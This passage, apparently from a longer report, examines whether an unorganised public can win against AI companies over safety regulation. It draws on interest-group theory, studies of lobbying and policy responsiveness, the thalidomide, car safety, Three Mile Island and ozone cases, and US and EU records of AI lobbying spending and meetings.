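Politicians may also serve people whom nobody has organised. In *Legislators and Interest Groups* (1986), the political economists Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger model legislators who need both campaign money and votes. A legislator who helps an industry loses votes if the people at home dislike the policy, and so wants more campaign money for the favour than a legislator whose voters don't care. Interest groups therefore seek help from legislators with indifferent voters, and voters who do care get some protection without organising.

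This protection is probably weaker for AI safety than for other public interests. An industry that wants a new law, such as preemption of state rules, needs a majority, which is hard to win if voters in many districts object. To stop a law, it may need only one committee chair from a district where voters aren't interested in the issue. On this reasoning, an attentive but unorganised public is better at blocking favours to AI companies than at getting safety rules passed.

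The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues in *Representative Government and Special Interest Politics* (2003) that special interests have an advantage because people know precisely what favours they receive from the government but have only a vague idea of what they pay for everyone else's. One of Lohmann's examples is the US sugar quota, which preserved 2,261 jobs at a cost to the country of $1.162 billion, or more than $500,000 per job. Sugar workers know that their jobs depend on the quota, while few shoppers know that it exists, so politicians who want to be re-elected favour the workers.

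Lohmann thinks free riding alone cannot explain policies that favour special interests. But it does play a part in *An Information Rationale for the Power of Special Interests* (1998), where monitoring politicians takes effort and smaller groups are better at getting their members to share that effort. An AI company can pay a lawyer to read every draft of a bill, whereas each citizen wants the drafts read but would prefer that someone else do it.

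If Lohmann is right, safety groups don't have to enrol millions of people. They could achieve a good deal by making politicians easier to watch, for example by publishing how each legislator voted on AI bills. But voters can check how a legislator voted more easily than they can tell whether the vote made anyone safer, so legislators may get no credit for averting a disaster.

### Legitimacy

Gunnar Trumbull of Harvard Business School thinks political scientists have put too much weight on organisation. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), which draws on cases from credit, retail, farming and pharmaceuticals in several countries, Trumbull argues that diffuse interests often win and that their main task is to convince legislators that their aims are legitimate. Consumers have an advantage here, because people are less likely to trust a group that has a lot to gain, such as a drug company asking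 for weaker rules.

Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) quotes the writer Jonathan Rauch's summary of Trumbull's reasons why large, unorganised groups can win. One is that officials can represent people who have not mobilised. When Franklin Roosevelt began the federal pension programme, retired people did not yet think of themselves as a political group, and the programme turned them into one. Weak groups can also ally with strong ones, as consumers do when they side with exporters against tariffs. Trumbull calls alliances of activists, companies and regulators "legitimacy coalitions". They form around a story about the public interest, usually about protecting people from harm or giving them access to something they want.

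Michael Munger, who co-wrote the 1986 model, accepts Trumbull's central finding but not the attack on Olson. In a 2013 review of Trumbull's book, Munger writes that Olson never denied that large groups form. Olson wanted to know why so many do when pure self-interest would keep them from forming, and pointed to selective incentives, ideology and social ties. Munger also complains that Trumbull confuses Olson's theory with Stigler's Chicago theory of capture. The two books may therefore conflict less than Trumbull suggests, although a reader of Trumbull would also look at whom legislators believe, in addition to the members and money that a reader of Olson would count.

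In AI policy, legitimacy could help either side, because safety groups can promise protection from harm and companies can promise access to better medicine and cheaper services. A safety group that depends on a billionaire, or on people who own shares in an AI company, may lose some of the trust that gives weak groups their influence. A frontier company that joins a safety coalition makes the coalition more powerful, but also invites the "Bootlegger and Baptist" suspicion that the rules exist to hurt the company's smaller rivals.

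### How attention changes the contest

In most of these theories, the public does better when more people pay attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines this effect in corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Culpepper found that the managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted when few voters cared. Legislators and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise, and much of the work took place in committees that the public did not follow. When more voters care about an issue, politicians have to answer to them, and expertise and private access count for less.

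Many decisions in AI regulation get little public attention. A legislature may debate in public whether to require safety tests, but someone must later decide which models to test, what counts as a pass, and who may conduct the test. Even if the public wins the debate over a law, it could lose these less visible disputes over how the law works.

Attention often follows a scandal. In *Billionaire Backlash*, a later book, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that scandals turn vague discontent into outrage and make it embarrassing for politicians to side with the companies involved, according to the British magazine Prospect. They came to this view by studying the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform passed after the 2008 crash, and argue that the crash alone was not enough to secure strong regulation. Lisa Kastner studied consumer groups, unions and charities in the same period and found that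 they used the opening created by the crash to build alliances with policymakers around a shared account of what had gone wrong.

In a 1972 article on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem usually fades, through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts worry about the problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it. Next they learn what they and others would have to give up to solve it. They grow bored or discouraged, and the issue finally enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

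Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it much, if its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold an audience. AI catastrophe meets the first two conditions for now, since most people have suffered nothing from it and many enjoy using AI. However, it might be exciting enough to hold an audience. Downs also noticed that agencies and programmes created in the enthusiastic stage often outlive the enthusiasm. A safety law that stays strong after the public loses interest would therefore fit his theory, but count against the simpler prediction that regulation weakens as attention fades.

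A burst of public attention produces a law only if someone has a proposal ready. The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three separate "streams": problems that people notice, policies that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and changes of public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens. Policy entrepreneurs may spend years preparing an idea and then attach it to whatever problem has just drawn public attention. An election can also open a window, without any disaster.

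Thomas Birkland studied the events that open policy windows. He defines a focusing event, or salience shock, as a sudden, uncommon event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, so a near miss can qualify. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public learns of the event at about the same time as officials do. An event has less effect on policy when no organised group explains what it means and demands a response, so shocks are more a help to movements that are already prepared than a substitute for them.

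### A catastrophe that has never happened

Most theories of salience shocks draw on disasters that happened, left survivors, and could happen again. An AI catastrophe that threatened everyone would differ in all three respects.

A past disaster leaves some people with a personal reason to campaign. When a bridge collapses, the families of the dead have more at stake than drivers in general, and they soon learn who the other families are. They become a concentrated interest within a diffuse one. A catastrophe that hasn't happened creates no such group. Cameron makes this point about the future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they don't yet know who they are. Everyone would be a victim of human extinction caused by AI, so no smaller group has more at stake than the rest. People whom AI has already harmed could campaign instead, but someone who has lost a job to AI may want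 different rules from someone who fears extinction.

Campaigners also have no past event to point to, so they must rely on expert warnings, tests in which models behave dangerously, and comparisons with other technologies. Opponents can dispute each of these in ways they could not dispute a collapsed bridge. But Birkland's definition allows for smaller incidents that reveal a larger danger, and Kingdon's theory does not require an incident.

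According to Cameron, politicians sometimes look after an unorganised public because they expect it to punish them later if something goes wrong. Extinction is the hardest problem for this account, because nobody would be left to vote politicians out or pass a law afterwards. The shock that prompts a law would have to be a smaller disaster that happens first.

The chance that an adequate law arrives before a catastrophe depends on how often smaller incidents occur and how likely each is to produce such a law. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, that an alarming but survivable incident happens every two years on average, and that one incident in ten produces an adequate law. If these chances stay constant and independent, the law has about an 83 per cent chance of arriving first. If alarming incidents happen only once every 20 years, the chance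 falls to 33 per cent.

The calculation treats all incidents alike, which is probably too optimistic. Legislators tend to respond to the incident they have just seen, so an AI-enabled fraud may lead to a fraud law that does nothing about loss of control. People could also conclude from a series of minor incidents that AI accidents are survivable. If the danger grows as models improve, a law that takes five years to pass and enforce may be adequate for the models that caused the alarm but not for the ones companies are building by then.

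## Evidence from other industries and past disasters

In the contest models, the public's chance of winning ranges from one in 20 million to near certainty, depending on the assumptions. Evidence from past disputes can narrow that range. Political scientists have compiled records of thousands of policy decisions, most of them American, and historians have traced what governments did after particular disasters.

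### Whose opinions policy follows

The best-known statistical study is a 2014 article by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens estimated support among people with middle incomes and, as a proxy for the rich, those at the 90th income percentile. Gilens also recorded which of 43 prominent interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether it happened within four years.

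The opinions of average citizens, the opinions of the affluent and the positions of interest groups each predict policy when tested separately. When all three are in the same model, average citizens' opinions barely predict it. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) reprints the coefficients, which are 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. With the other factors held constant, a policy change has an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people support it and a 45 per cent chance if four in five do. The chance stays near 30 per cent however many average citizens support the change.

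Gilens and Page also found that business groups together had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in a typical dispute. This fits Olson's theory, which predicts that more business groups than mass-membership groups will exist.

Gilens and Page's statistical model can't easily separate the influence of middle-income and affluent people, because the two groups mostly want the same things. Their support for the 1,779 proposals had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent. In more than a fifth of the trials, the results still showed average citizens having essentially no influence.

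*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, uses a simpler method, counting how often each group got the outcome it wanted. Majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of the proposals. They disagreed on 185, of which the affluent won 98 and the middle 87, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The affluent were somewhat more successful at getting new policies passed, with 37 per cent of the changes that only they favoured passing, against 26 per cent of those that only the middle favoured.

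Gilens had already answered a similar argument in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* by distinguishing a group's influence over policy from a match between policy and the group's wishes. If average citizens get what they want only because richer people want it too, they have no protection when the two groups disagree.

The most damaging criticism comes from *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026). In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points, and found that policy ignored the poor. Enns shows that this restriction can produce that result by itself. Proposals with more support from the poor were more likely to pass, both among those the affluent liked more and among those the poor liked more. But the proposals the affluent liked more passed more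 often overall and had less support from the poor, so combining the two groups hides the effect of poor people's support, a problem known as Simpson's paradox. Enns built 1,000 artificial datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence and applied Gilens's method to them. The typical estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens had found in the real data.

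Enns does not conclude that the poor have equal influence, because even after the correction, the opinions of the two groups are too similar to show whom politicians listen to. The data can still be used to compare the public as a whole with interest groups. In Enns's model, the coefficient is 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, and the difference between the first two is within the margin of error.

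The claim that ordinary people's opinions count for nothing in AI regulation has therefore lost its main statistical support. Two gaps in the data still favour the pessimistic view. Pollsters ask about issues that people have heard of, so the data mostly omit the obscure clauses where an industry might do best. The data also contain nothing about the billionaires and companies that can fund a super PAC. Gilens's "affluent" family earned about $155,000 a year in 2022 dollars, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California.

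### What money buys

To study lobbying, Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists picked organisations at random from the federal register of lobbyists, with better odds for the more active ones, and asked each about the last issue it had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, many of which had never made the news. They then interviewed more than 300 people, grouped everyone involved into sides by the outcome they wanted, and added up each side's money, lobbyists, members and official allies.

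*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) found that the richer side in lobbying disputes won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the resource measured, which is about what chance would produce. The project's book, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), attributes less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure to resources. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy at all.

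Money on one side of a dispute tends to attract money on the other, and rich groups recruit poor ones. When telephone companies wanted to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills, they paid for the whole campaign but brought in consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to make it about customers. The alliance had money, popularity and no organised opponent, and only two members of the House voted against the bill, but it failed because the Senate ran out of time. In another dispute, the American Bankers Association had a large campaign fund and contacts in every district, but it failed to stop the spread of credit unions, which people associated with small-town life.

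Citizen groups had more weight than their numbers suggest, making up about 14 per cent of registered lobbying organisations but 26 per cent of the major participants in these disputes. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) similarly reports that the interest groups policy historians credit with important changes in the law are often advocacy groups rather than businesses. However, historians mostly write about laws that passed, and a business lobby's greatest success may be a forgotten bill that it blocked.

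The 98 issues also exclude problems that nobody had organised around, because every issue came from somebody who was already lobbying. A review of the book for the Cato Institute notes that money did at least secure a part in the policy debate, and that the concerns of the poor were absent from it. Existing policy reflects the lobbying of earlier years. If an industry got the main policies it wanted long ago, a study of attempts to change the law will find only that change is hard. That difficulty helps AI companies resist a federal safety law but hinders them in seeking preemption.

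Campaign donations look even less like a purchase. In the 2000 elections, US campaigns for national office cost about $3 billion, while the federal government was spending nearly $1.8 trillion a year. If donations bought policy at a price close to its value, companies should have given far more. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed the existing research and found that only one study in four supported the idea that donations buy legislators' votes. Its own analysis, which allowed for fixed differences between legislators and between their constituents, found little relationship between donations and votes. A senator from a farm state, for instance, may receive money from farmers and vote for farm subsidies, but would probably vote for them without the money. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most giving is a form of political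 participation by individuals, who give more as they get richer.

That would help explain the small contributions, which fit poorly with Grossman and Helpman's model. But a recorded vote is only the last stage of a bill, and a donor might gain more from an amendment in committee or a hearing that never takes place. A threat can also work without any spending. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan call this the iceberg theory of campaign contributions. If a legislator gives way because a group might spend $10 million on an opponent, no spending will appear in the records. Super PACs, which began in 2010, make such threats more credible than they were when Ansolabehere and colleagues wrote.

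### Rules that few people read

After a legislature passes a law, an agency usually writes the detailed rules. US agencies publish a draft, invite comments and issue a final version. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 such rules and almost 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

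The pattern continues at the White House, where officials review important rules before they take effect. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these reviews. A rule was more likely to change if only business groups had lobbied the reviewers, but not if only public-interest groups had.

These are correlations, and businesses may be more persuasive partly because they know more. A chemical company, for example, can support its claim that a deadline is impossible with engineering drawings. The rules in the first study received only about 50 comments each, so the study provides little evidence about rules that attract public attention. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a separate study of 40 rules, found that attention from Congress reduced the influence of interest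 groups, while attention from the president did not.

Together with the lobbying study, this fits Culpepper's finding that business does best when few people are watching. Both sides find allies in open disputes in Congress, but business may be the only side with staff to comment on an agency's proposed rules. Supporters of an AI safety law would have to keep paying staff to take part in the agency's rulemaking after the law passed.

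### Relief and preparedness

Voters can give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters, whatever industry does. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US government spending on natural disasters with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage, so politicians were passing up a very good investment because it won them no votes.

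The $15 figure is uncertain. *Disaster Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an earlier draft in which Healy put the reduction in damage at $8.30. Either number would justify far more preparedness than the government paid for. But the draft also puts average preparedness spending at $195 million a year, which is less than a dollar per American. Voters may have failed to reward it because they did not know it existed.

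*Why are Americans reluctant to invest in disaster preparedness?* (2021), a Phys.org article about research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel and a colleague, supports this reading. Only 3 per cent of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to preparedness. The researchers traced opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information about its advantages over relief, rather than a lack of personal experience of disasters. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of AI safety laws, because information may be easier to supply than foresight. Such laws are purely preparedness, though, because extinction would leave no relief effort for politicians to take credit for.

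### Four cases

A diffuse public has occasionally won large victories, though averages over hundreds of issues obscure them. Four well-known cases from the twentieth century show how this happened.

| | Who organised | What raised attention | What followed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1962 | A senator and committee staff, against drug makers | Birth defects from thalidomide, mostly abroad | A US law requiring proof that drugs work, and approval before sale | Still in force, with faster approval since the 1990s |
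| Cars, 1966 | Ralph Nader, doctors and a few senators, against car makers | A book, then General Motors' investigation of its author | Compulsory federal safety standards | Still in force, with long delays over particular devices |
| Nuclear power, 1979 | An existing protest movement, against utilities and reactor makers | A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island | New rules from the regulator and an industry inspection body | Both survive, but Congress now wants faster licensing |
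| Ozone, 1987 | Scientists, environmental groups and officials, joined late by producers | A forecast in 1974 and a hole over Antarctica in 1985 | An international treaty limiting ozone-destroying chemicals | Still in force and much stricter |

**Drugs.** Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices. By early summer 1962, a Senate committee had greatly weakened his drug bill. In July, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The company that wanted to sell it in the United States had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously within three months of the report.

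The new law did not closely match the scandal that produced it. Thalidomide was unsafe, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under existing law. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove their drugs effective, because that requirement was in the bill at hand. Kefauver's plan to lower prices by weakening drug patents, which the companies strongly opposed, did not survive. So the shock helped those who had a proposal ready, as Kingdon's theory predicts, but even at the height of the alarm the industry kept the patent protection it may have valued most.

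Peltzman, whose model of regulation balances producers against consumers, argued in 1973 that the 1962 US drug amendments had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. Patients who die waiting for a drug are also a diffuse interest.

**Cars.** Nearly 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year in the mid-1960s, but no single crash made car design a national issue. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that manufacturers neglected safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. When this became public in March 1966, the company's president had to apologise before a Senate committee. That summer the Senate passed its safety bill by 76 votes to none, and the House passed its own by 317 to none.

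This closely fits Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, since drivers never organised and one activist, Ralph Nader, made it politically risky for senators to side with the industry. It also fits Culpepper and Lee's argument that outrage at a company has more political effect than the harm itself. Nader sued General Motors for invading his privacy and used the $425,000 settlement to help fund further campaigns.

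The law lasted, but its supporters had to keep fighting over what it required. Regulators first proposed automatic protection for passengers, such as airbags, in 1969. Front airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the 1998 model year, after lawsuits, reversals by different presidents and a further act of Congress. The public sometimes opposed safety measures too. In 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring a device that stopped a car from starting until the front passengers fastened their seat belts, because drivers hated it.

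**Nuclear power.** The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation, and later studies found no clear effect on health. But about 140,000 people left their homes in alarm, and the existing anti-nuclear movement held some of its largest demonstrations that year.

Congress passed no sweeping new safety law after the Three Mile Island accident. Most of the response came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. A presidential commission proposed replacing the regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator, but this never happened. Within nine months the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because they understood that another accident at the worst-run plant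 could close all the others.

Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had nearly stopped new orders for nuclear plants in the United States before the Three Mile Island accident, so people overstate its effect when they say, as they often do, that it ended construction. The political mood later became more favorable to nuclear power. In 2024 Congress passed a law telling the regulator to license new reactors more quickly, although the inspection body and the emergency plans remain.

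**Ozone.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Producers and users then formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist further rules. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1986 the alliance said it would accept international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later.

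The industry changed its position before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole, so the hole alone does not explain the change. American producers expected stricter rules at home anyway, and an international agreement would bind their foreign competitors too. DuPont, the largest producer, also had a good chance of selling the substitutes. CFCs brought in only a few per cent of its revenue, so a phase-out did not threaten the company's survival. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the US government was willing to lead because, by its own estimates, the benefits to Americans alone were far greater than the costs.

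The treaty's members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, a selective incentive in Olson's sense, to counter free riding directly. The original target was to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Within five years the members had replaced it with a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

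### What carries over to AI

In most of these cases, people could see the harm, and survive it, before governments passed laws. Children had been born with missing limbs, and nearly every family knew someone who had been in a car crash. Three Mile Island was a near miss, but it happened at a place reporters could visit. The ozone treaty is the best precedent for acting on a forecast, because governments signed it before anyone could identify a person the ozone hole had killed. But they had a measurement that was getting worse from year to year and a theory linking it to skin cancer. AI has no single measurement of danger that experts accept in the same way.

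DuPont's change of position applies only partly to AI. Like DuPont, a leading AI company may accept a rule that also binds its competitors, especially if it expects to meet the standard more cheaply than they can. But DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a chemical company, while a company that only builds frontier models would have no other business to fall back on if those models were strictly limited. A similar bargain is therefore more likely over rules for testing and releasing the models than over rules against building them.

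Utilities' reasons for inspecting one another may apply better to AI. A disaster at one AI company could bring strict rules for all of them, which gives careful companies a reason to watch careless ones. But the nuclear industry had a regulator that could shut plants down, and its members did not compete for the same customers. AI companies do compete for customers, and might be reluctant to let a rival's engineers look at their models.

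The cases also suggest which kinds of law keep up with a changing technology. US car regulators had to win a new fight for each device. The drug law makes a company prove its case before selling a drug, so the law applies even to drugs that nobody had imagined in 1962. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. Either design would suit AI better than a list of tests for today's models, although the drug law shows that a burden of proof can delay useful products.

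These four cases are famous because they led to laws, so they are a poor guide to how often public alarm leads to laws. Suppose that 100 disasters occur and ten lead to strong laws. If scholars write about eight of those ten but only four of the other 90, their readers will think that two-thirds of disasters lead to strong laws, when only a tenth do.

Congress has not always passed major reforms after a well-publicized disaster. In 2010 the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The House passed a bill to tighten safety rules and remove the $75 million cap on oil companies' liability for damages, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2017 thieves took the personal data of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files but passed no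 general law on data security. Both events had wide publicity, an identifiable company to blame and reform proposals in circulation, much like the drug and car cases that did lead to laws. A serious AI incident that met the same conditions could therefore still end without a law.

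## Records of lobbying and participation in AI policy

In other industries, business did best where few people were watching, such as when agencies wrote detailed rules. The United States has few binding federal rules on AI so far, but public records show who is trying to shape them. These records test the first prediction, that industry would organise far more than the public.

### What the companies spend

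Companies that lobby the US federal government must report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. The table gives totals, in millions of dollars, for some of the main AI developers, the chip maker Nvidia and the investor Andreessen Horowitz. Most figures come from articles by the news site Axios, including Axios (2025). Nvidia's latest figure comes from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Dashes mark quarters for which neither source gave a figure.

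| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | – | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | – |
| Google | – | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | – | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | – | – | – |

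Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending started small and has grown quickly. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but Meta spent more than twice as much in that half-year as the two companies combined. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most of the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million.

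Lobbying spending has not grown steadily or at every company. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic cut their spending at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2024, while the chip makers Intel and Qualcomm made large cuts.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.5 million. POGO apparently counts something that the other sources leave out, so its third-quarter total can't be used as the table's next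 column.

Some of Anthropic's increase in lobbying spending had little to do with safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) connects the jump in early 2026 to the company's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline and set off urgent negotiations. A company may therefore spend more on lobbying either to block a law or to deal with its own trouble with the government.

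Spending is also a poor guide to success. In the second quarter of 2025, Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion and spent only $620,000 on lobbying, yet Axios noted that it was winning major victories in Washington. It tripled its spending in the following quarter. Issue One's wider group of 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on all subjects in the first half of 2026, less than the $50 million campaign for a single safety bill in the worked example. These sums are small for an industry with so much at stake, much like the campaign donations that puzzled Ansolabehere and colleagues.

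### Who employs the lobbyists

The most complete count of AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres or self-driving vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, a quarter of the federal total, worked on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The number of organisations employing them rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

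Many lobbyists work for several clients. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client in 2025, of which 5,016 (82 per cent) were for companies or their trade associations. Of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists, 91 represented corporate interests. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91 lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

The other 18 per cent worked for clients such as unions, universities and advocacy groups. A university seeking research money does not represent people at risk from AI, so safety groups' share must be below 18 per cent, and probably well below. However, AI lobbying may be no more one-sided than American lobbying in general. Citizen groups' share was about 14 per cent in Baumgartner's study, although that study counted organisations and Public Citizen counted pairings.

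The corporate lobbyists also want different things. Fewer than a third worked for software companies. Others worked for hospitals, retailers, film studios and weapons makers, some of which buy AI and some of which fear it. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants payment for the music that AI companies train on, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The association's chief executive thinks the Trump administration has moved towards its position. In Wilson's terms, this dispute is interest-group politics, with organised money on both sides. AI companies face no such opponent over catastrophic risk, because no industry is losing revenue from a disaster that hasn't happened.

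AI companies also disagree among themselves, though they unite more easily over getting data centres built than over how to regulate AI models. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobby on chip export controls, which Anthropic supports and Nvidia has fought. But Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Data Center Coalition, whose spending more than tripled in a year, to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

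Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, is right that most of the people lobbying Congress about AI work for businesses. But he exaggerates in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Some of the lobbying money comes from Anthropic, which asks for binding rules, and some from industries that want stricter rules for AI companies.

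### What the filings leave out

The law does not require companies to break down their lobbying spending by subject, so their filings don't show how much went to AI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Meta's filing for the second quarter of 2026 covers children's safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other issues. If all of OpenAI's $1.2 million went to AI, Meta could have spent half as much on the subject (a tenth of its $6 million) or two and a half times as much (half of its $6 million).

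Even AI companies with no other business lobby on many issues besides catastrophic risk. OpenAI's filing for the same quarter lists copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Anthropic's includes AI safety standards, but also military procurement and AI in health care.

Totals for the same company can also differ. For that quarter, Axios gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gives $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet, probably because Alphabet's subsidiaries file separately. Bloomberg Government adds together the totals for several Google companies for this reason.

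Spending on AI lobbying is hard to estimate. Bloomberg Government's total for 2025, almost $130 million, is too low in one respect, because it covers only what outside lobbying firms earned and omits companies' own staff. But it is also inflated, because it includes the full value of any contract that mentions AI among other subjects and uses search terms as broad as "big data" and "internet of things".

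Some work never appears in the filings. Forbes Tate, a Washington firm, advises the defence company TurbineOne on how to talk about AI but is not registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees. People who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client generally don't have to register either. Federal filings also omit lobbying in state capitals, where much of the dispute over AI safety has taken place, and advertising aimed at the public. The $10 million campaign for a federal framework by Leading the Future's advocacy arm cost more than OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

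Because of these gaps, the records probably omit more activity by industry than by safety groups, since companies have more to spend on consultants and advertising. Filling the gaps would probably strengthen the evidence for the first prediction.

### Brussels

The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024, so companies there also lobby over how officials will apply existing rules. Organisations that want to meet senior EU officials must join a public register and estimate what they spend on lobbying each year. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital industry's entries and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, €10 million. The industry employed the equivalent of about 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. As in Washington, these totals cover every subject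 the companies lobby on, not only AI.

Meeting logs come closer to measuring access on AI alone. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI law. Companies and trade associations took part in 84 of them, civil society groups in 12 and academics in one. Industry's share was 87 per cent, close to the 82 per cent that Public Citizen found for American lobbyists, even though the EU has a stronger reputation for regulating technology. The logs omitted meetings with the junior officials who often draft the text.

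People also move between government and the companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who later became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral. Lobbying registers don't measure the value of a former minister's knowledge of how government works.

### Comments to federal agencies

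Anyone can write to a US agency when it asks for comments, so public comments are the easiest way to take part. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined who comments on AI and what evidence they offer. They found 40 federal dockets (the files in which an agency collects comments on a proposed rule or a request for information) that were strongly related to AI and led to a published government response. Filtering left 2,664 substantive comments. Businesses were the largest group, with 709.

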